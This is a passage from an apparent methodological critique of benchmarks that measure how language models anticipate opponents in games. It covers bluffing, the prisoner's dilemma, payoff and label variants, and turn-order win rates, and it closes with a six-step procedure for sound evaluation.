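Leaving out the empty answers doesn't fully solve the problem. A model is most likely to run out of tokens when its reasoning is longest, so the remaining answers may come from easier decisions. Raising the token limit and running the games again is safer.

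### A target from a different game

In each round of the bluffing game, both players secretly receive a number from 1 to 6. Each claims to have that number or a higher one, and sets a threshold at which it will challenge the other's claim. The player with the higher claim earns 3 points, and each player earns 1 if they tie. If a player challenges a bluff, the challenger gains 4 points and the bluffer loses 4. If the challenged claim is honest, the challenger loses 2 and the honest player gains 2.

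The first version of the paper compared the models with a target bluffing rate of 34.0 percent for players with a 1, 2 or 3. That figure came from different payoffs, under which players collected the value they claimed. Pechon-Elkins and Chun later solved the game that the software ran and found an equilibrium in which a player with a 1 claims 5 or 6, a player with a 2 claims 3 or 4, and everyone else is honest. The correct target for players with a 1, 2 or 3 is therefore two thirds. Every claim of 3 or more is then a bluff one time in three, so challenging it exactly breaks even.

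The first version also reported that the models converged to within 4 percent of the target. In the last two rounds, the models that answered bluffed with 277 of 538 low numbers, or 51.5 percent. The parser's defaults added 268 low numbers and no bluffs, which lowered the recorded rate to 34.4 percent. Together, the wrong target and the parser fault made the models appear to learn the equilibrium.

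An average bluffing rate can mislead even when it is compared with the right target. In the main games, Claude Haiku bluffed with 73 percent of its low numbers, fairly close to the equilibrium average of two thirds. But it bluffed 50 percent of the time with a 1, 82 percent with a 2 and 88 percent with a 3, while the equilibrium rates are 100, 100 and 0. The average hid the fact that Haiku bluffed too rarely with a 1, where bluffing matters most. Honesty with a 1 gives up a quarter of a point in a game worth 1.375 points per round, whereas bluffing with a 3 earns the same as honesty against an equilibrium opponent.

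The benchmark also gave each model a score called λ, taken from quantal response equilibrium, a theory of imperfect play. A λ of 0 means the model chooses at random, and a higher λ means it more reliably chooses the option with the higher payoff. GPT-4o mini had the highest λ in the bluffing game, although it bluffed with only 11 percent of its low numbers. The corrected paper discloses that the formula for λ still uses the old payoffs. A player can bluff at a fixed rate without considering how its opponent will reply. For the models with reliable data, assuming a single fixed rate for each model predicted its choices in new games at least as well as λ or the equilibrium did.

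### An end that the players could not see

The most serious error for a claim about anticipation was in the prisoner's dilemma. Every game lasted 15 rounds, but the prompt gave only the current round number. The first version nevertheless compared the models' cooperation with constant defection, the result of backward induction.

Backward induction requires a known last round, so a player who knows only that this is round 15 cannot use it, because there may be a round 16.

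Suppose a player thinks there is always a probability *q* of another round, and expects its opponent to cooperate until the first defection and defect forever after. In this game, mutual cooperation pays 3 per round, mutual defection pays 1, and a lone defector gets 5. Cooperating throughout is worth 3/(1 − *q*), while defecting now is worth 5 + *q*/(1 − *q*), so cooperation is at least as good whenever *q* is one half or more. Such a player cooperates because of the reply it expects, but the benchmark would have scored this as a failure to look ahead, while giving a perfect score to a player that defected out of habit.

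More data or a better parser could not have fixed this fault, because it changes which move is right. Among real answers, the cooperation rate was 94.5 percent in the first two rounds and 89.5 percent in rounds 11 to 15. These rates are consistent with expecting the game to continue, but also with kindness or habit. The lack of a late collapse in cooperation isn't evidence against backward induction, because the models had no information that the end was near. Chupilkin's attack game was more informative because some prompts included the number of rounds and others didn't.

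### Wording and format

Pechon-Elkins and Chun also tested whether the description of the bluffing game mattered. Copies of the same model played ten games under each of three descriptions: the original, a formal academic one, and a bare list of payoffs. The first version of the paper reported that both new descriptions eliminated bluffing. But the analysis program had looked for the moves in a part of the log that was empty for these games and reported the missing data as zero. The corrected bluffing rates, for players with a 1, 2 or 3, reverse the result.

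| Description | GPT-4o mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.9% | 58.8% |
| Formal | 67.4% | 58.9% |
| Bare payoffs | 65.0% | 57.7% |

With the original wording, GPT-4o mini seems not to understand that bluffing is advantageous. With the other two wordings, it bluffs on average at almost exactly the equilibrium rate. The cause is uncertain because the descriptions differed in more than style. Only the original used the word "bluff", which may have made the model bluff less. The other two showed the allowed claims as a range starting at the player's own number, which may have drawn the model's attention to higher claims.

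Reformatting a prompt is an even smaller change, but it can have a larger effect. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a model play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. The prompt announced the number of rounds and described the player as someone who maximizes long-term payoff and looks for patterns to exploit. In 30 games per format, GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2 percent of the time when this description was a short paragraph and 23.0 percent of the time when it was a bullet list with nearly the same words.

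The table shows the largest difference in cooperation, in percentage points, between any two versions of each part of the prompt.

| Part of the prompt | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format of the player's description | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| Wording of the rules | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0 | 8.8 |
| Layout of the history | 6.2 | 2.7 | 13.8 | 1.0 |

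Both of Gemini's lower figures could be due to chance, as could the layout effects for Haiku and DeepSeek.

These differences are large enough to reverse a conclusion about anticipation. A player that defects only in the last of ten rounds cooperates 90 percent of the time. To reach 98.2 percent, GPT-5.2 must have cooperated in at least 82 percent of last rounds, when the other player could no longer respond. An evaluator who used only the paragraph would conclude that GPT-5.2 ignores the end of the game, while one who used only the bullet list might conclude that it uses backward induction.

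Interaction between the copies seems to account for part of the effect. Against four fixed programs, the same format change shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of only 27 points. Claude Haiku's and Gemini's cooperation also changed less against the programs than against copies of themselves, but DeepSeek's changed more. When two copies play each other, each can respond to the other's defections, so a small early difference can grow. This can't happen in a game with a single first move and a single reply.

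This experiment counts an answer as a defection if it is still unreadable after one retry, much like the benchmark with the faulty parser. A format that produced more unreadable answers than another would therefore appear to make the model less cooperative.

### Checks for memorised play

A model may have learned from its training data that defecting is the textbook answer to the prisoner's dilemma. One way to check is to change the names or the payoffs. In March 2026, Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues did both with six models in *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, testing two of them with and without extended thinking.

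The prisoner's dilemma in this test pays each player 4 for mutual cooperation and 2 for mutual defection. If only one player defects, the defector gets 6 and the other player gets 1. One variant keeps the names "cooperate" and "defect" but uses the payoffs of a Stag Hunt. Mutual cooperation then pays 6 each and a lone defector gets only 4, so the best reply to cooperation is to cooperate. The table shows the average total over 16 rounds when two copies of a model played each other with the simplest prompt.

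| Model | Prisoner's dilemma payoffs | Stag Hunt payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64 | 96 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64 | 96 |
| Mistral Large | 61.4 | 66.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 36.8 | 43.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking | 32 | 68 |

Two players who cooperate in all 16 rounds earn 64 in the original game and 96 under the new incentives. Claude 3.7 and Llama got these scores, so they made the same moves in both games. A model that always cooperates would get the same scores without reading the payoffs, yet Georgousis and colleagues treat the scores of 96 as evidence that the strongest models adapted to the new incentives.

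Claude Sonnet 4's results are better evidence, although the paper describes its play as unstable. It scored 32 in one game, which is what two players earn by always defecting, and averaged 68 in the other, which shows that the new payoffs changed its behaviour. However, that average comes from only five games with very different scores.

In another variant, the researchers kept the prisoner's dilemma payoffs but renamed the actions "stag" and "hare". The published totals for this variant can't be right, because many pairs average 96 points per player. These payoffs give two players at most 8 points per round between them, or 64 each over the game. In the variant with both new names and new payoffs, the totals never exceed 64, although 96 should be possible, so the paper has probably swapped the two sets of results. If so, the new names made little difference to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7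 and Llama, but Mistral's average fell from 61.4 to 52.6. The paper's finding that new names make models much slower to recognise a simple opponent also seems to come from the game with new payoffs.

Georgousis and colleagues also tripled the stakes in rock-paper-scissors whenever Rock meets Paper. The equilibrium is to play Scissors three fifths of the time and Rock and Paper one fifth each, because Scissors beats players who choose Paper for its triple win. But they expected a good player to favour the actions with higher rewards, so by their criterion a model that favoured Paper would look more sensitive to incentives than one that had solved the game.

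A model's word choice sometimes reveals that it is drawing on memorised material. *Tracing LLM Reasoning Processes with Strategic Games* used a tower defence game in which every defender was a soldier, but several models wrote about "peashooters", a unit in the well-known game *Plants vs. Zombies*. The developers then redesigned the game to remove cues that could prompt this kind of recall.

### Win rates by turn order

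The same 2025 study compares how often each of its 12 models won when it went first and when it didn't. When going first, Gemini 2 Flash won 13.2 percentage points more often, while ChatGPT-4o won 21.7 points less often and Qwen-Max 16.7. Each model played about 360 rounds. If half were in each order, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to ten points, so these three gaps are probably not just chance.

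The results don't reflect the use of commitment, because the two models wrote their strategies independently and a simulator then ran both. The model that went first had not made a choice that the other could see and respond to.

A gap in win rates between roles would be hard to interpret even if the moves were visible. Suppose two players take turns removing one, two or three counters from a pile of four, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The second player can always win by taking whatever is left. Against an opponent who moves at random, a perfect player wins two thirds of games when going first and all of them when going second. A player who also moves at random wins one third when going first and two thirds when going second. Both players win 33 percentage points less often when going first, so the gap alone doesn't distinguish a player who anticipates every reply from one who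 anticipates none.

### A procedure for a sound test

An evaluator could avoid most of these errors with six steps.

1. **Solve the game as implemented.** Take the payoffs from the code, solve the game with a program, and check that no player can gain by departing from the solution. This check would have exposed the original bluffing strategy, which loses about 1.05 points per round to the best reply. Then run simple scripted players through the whole system, including one that returns nothing, and confirm that their scores are right.

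2. **State the horizon.** Give the number of rounds, or the chance of another round, in every prompt. If the players move only once, say so.

3. **Log invalid answers.** Save the raw text and never replace a missing answer with a move. Report the number of invalid answers by model, version and round. If many are missing, calculate the result under both extremes. With 100 runs of the Up/Down game, 60 answers of Down, 20 of Up and 20 missing, the true rate of Down could be anywhere from 60 to 80 percent.

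4. **Vary the labels and the payoff scale.** Renaming the actions or multiplying every payoff by ten should leave the model's choice unchanged. Add at least one change of payoffs that reverses the right move, because a model that always makes the same move would pass the other checks. Measures such as λ need care here: if the payoffs are ten times as large and the choices stay the same, λ is one tenth as large.

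5. **Include a version without a reply.** Hide the first move or remove the power to refuse, and report how much the model's choice changes.

6. **Report results by prompt.** Write several wordings and formats in advance and publish the result for each. A model that plays Down half the time under every wording is very different from one that always plays Down under half of them and never under the rest, but their averages are the same. Ye and colleagues suggest stating the claim before running the variations, then classifying it as robust, limited in scope, sensitive to implementation, or inconclusive.
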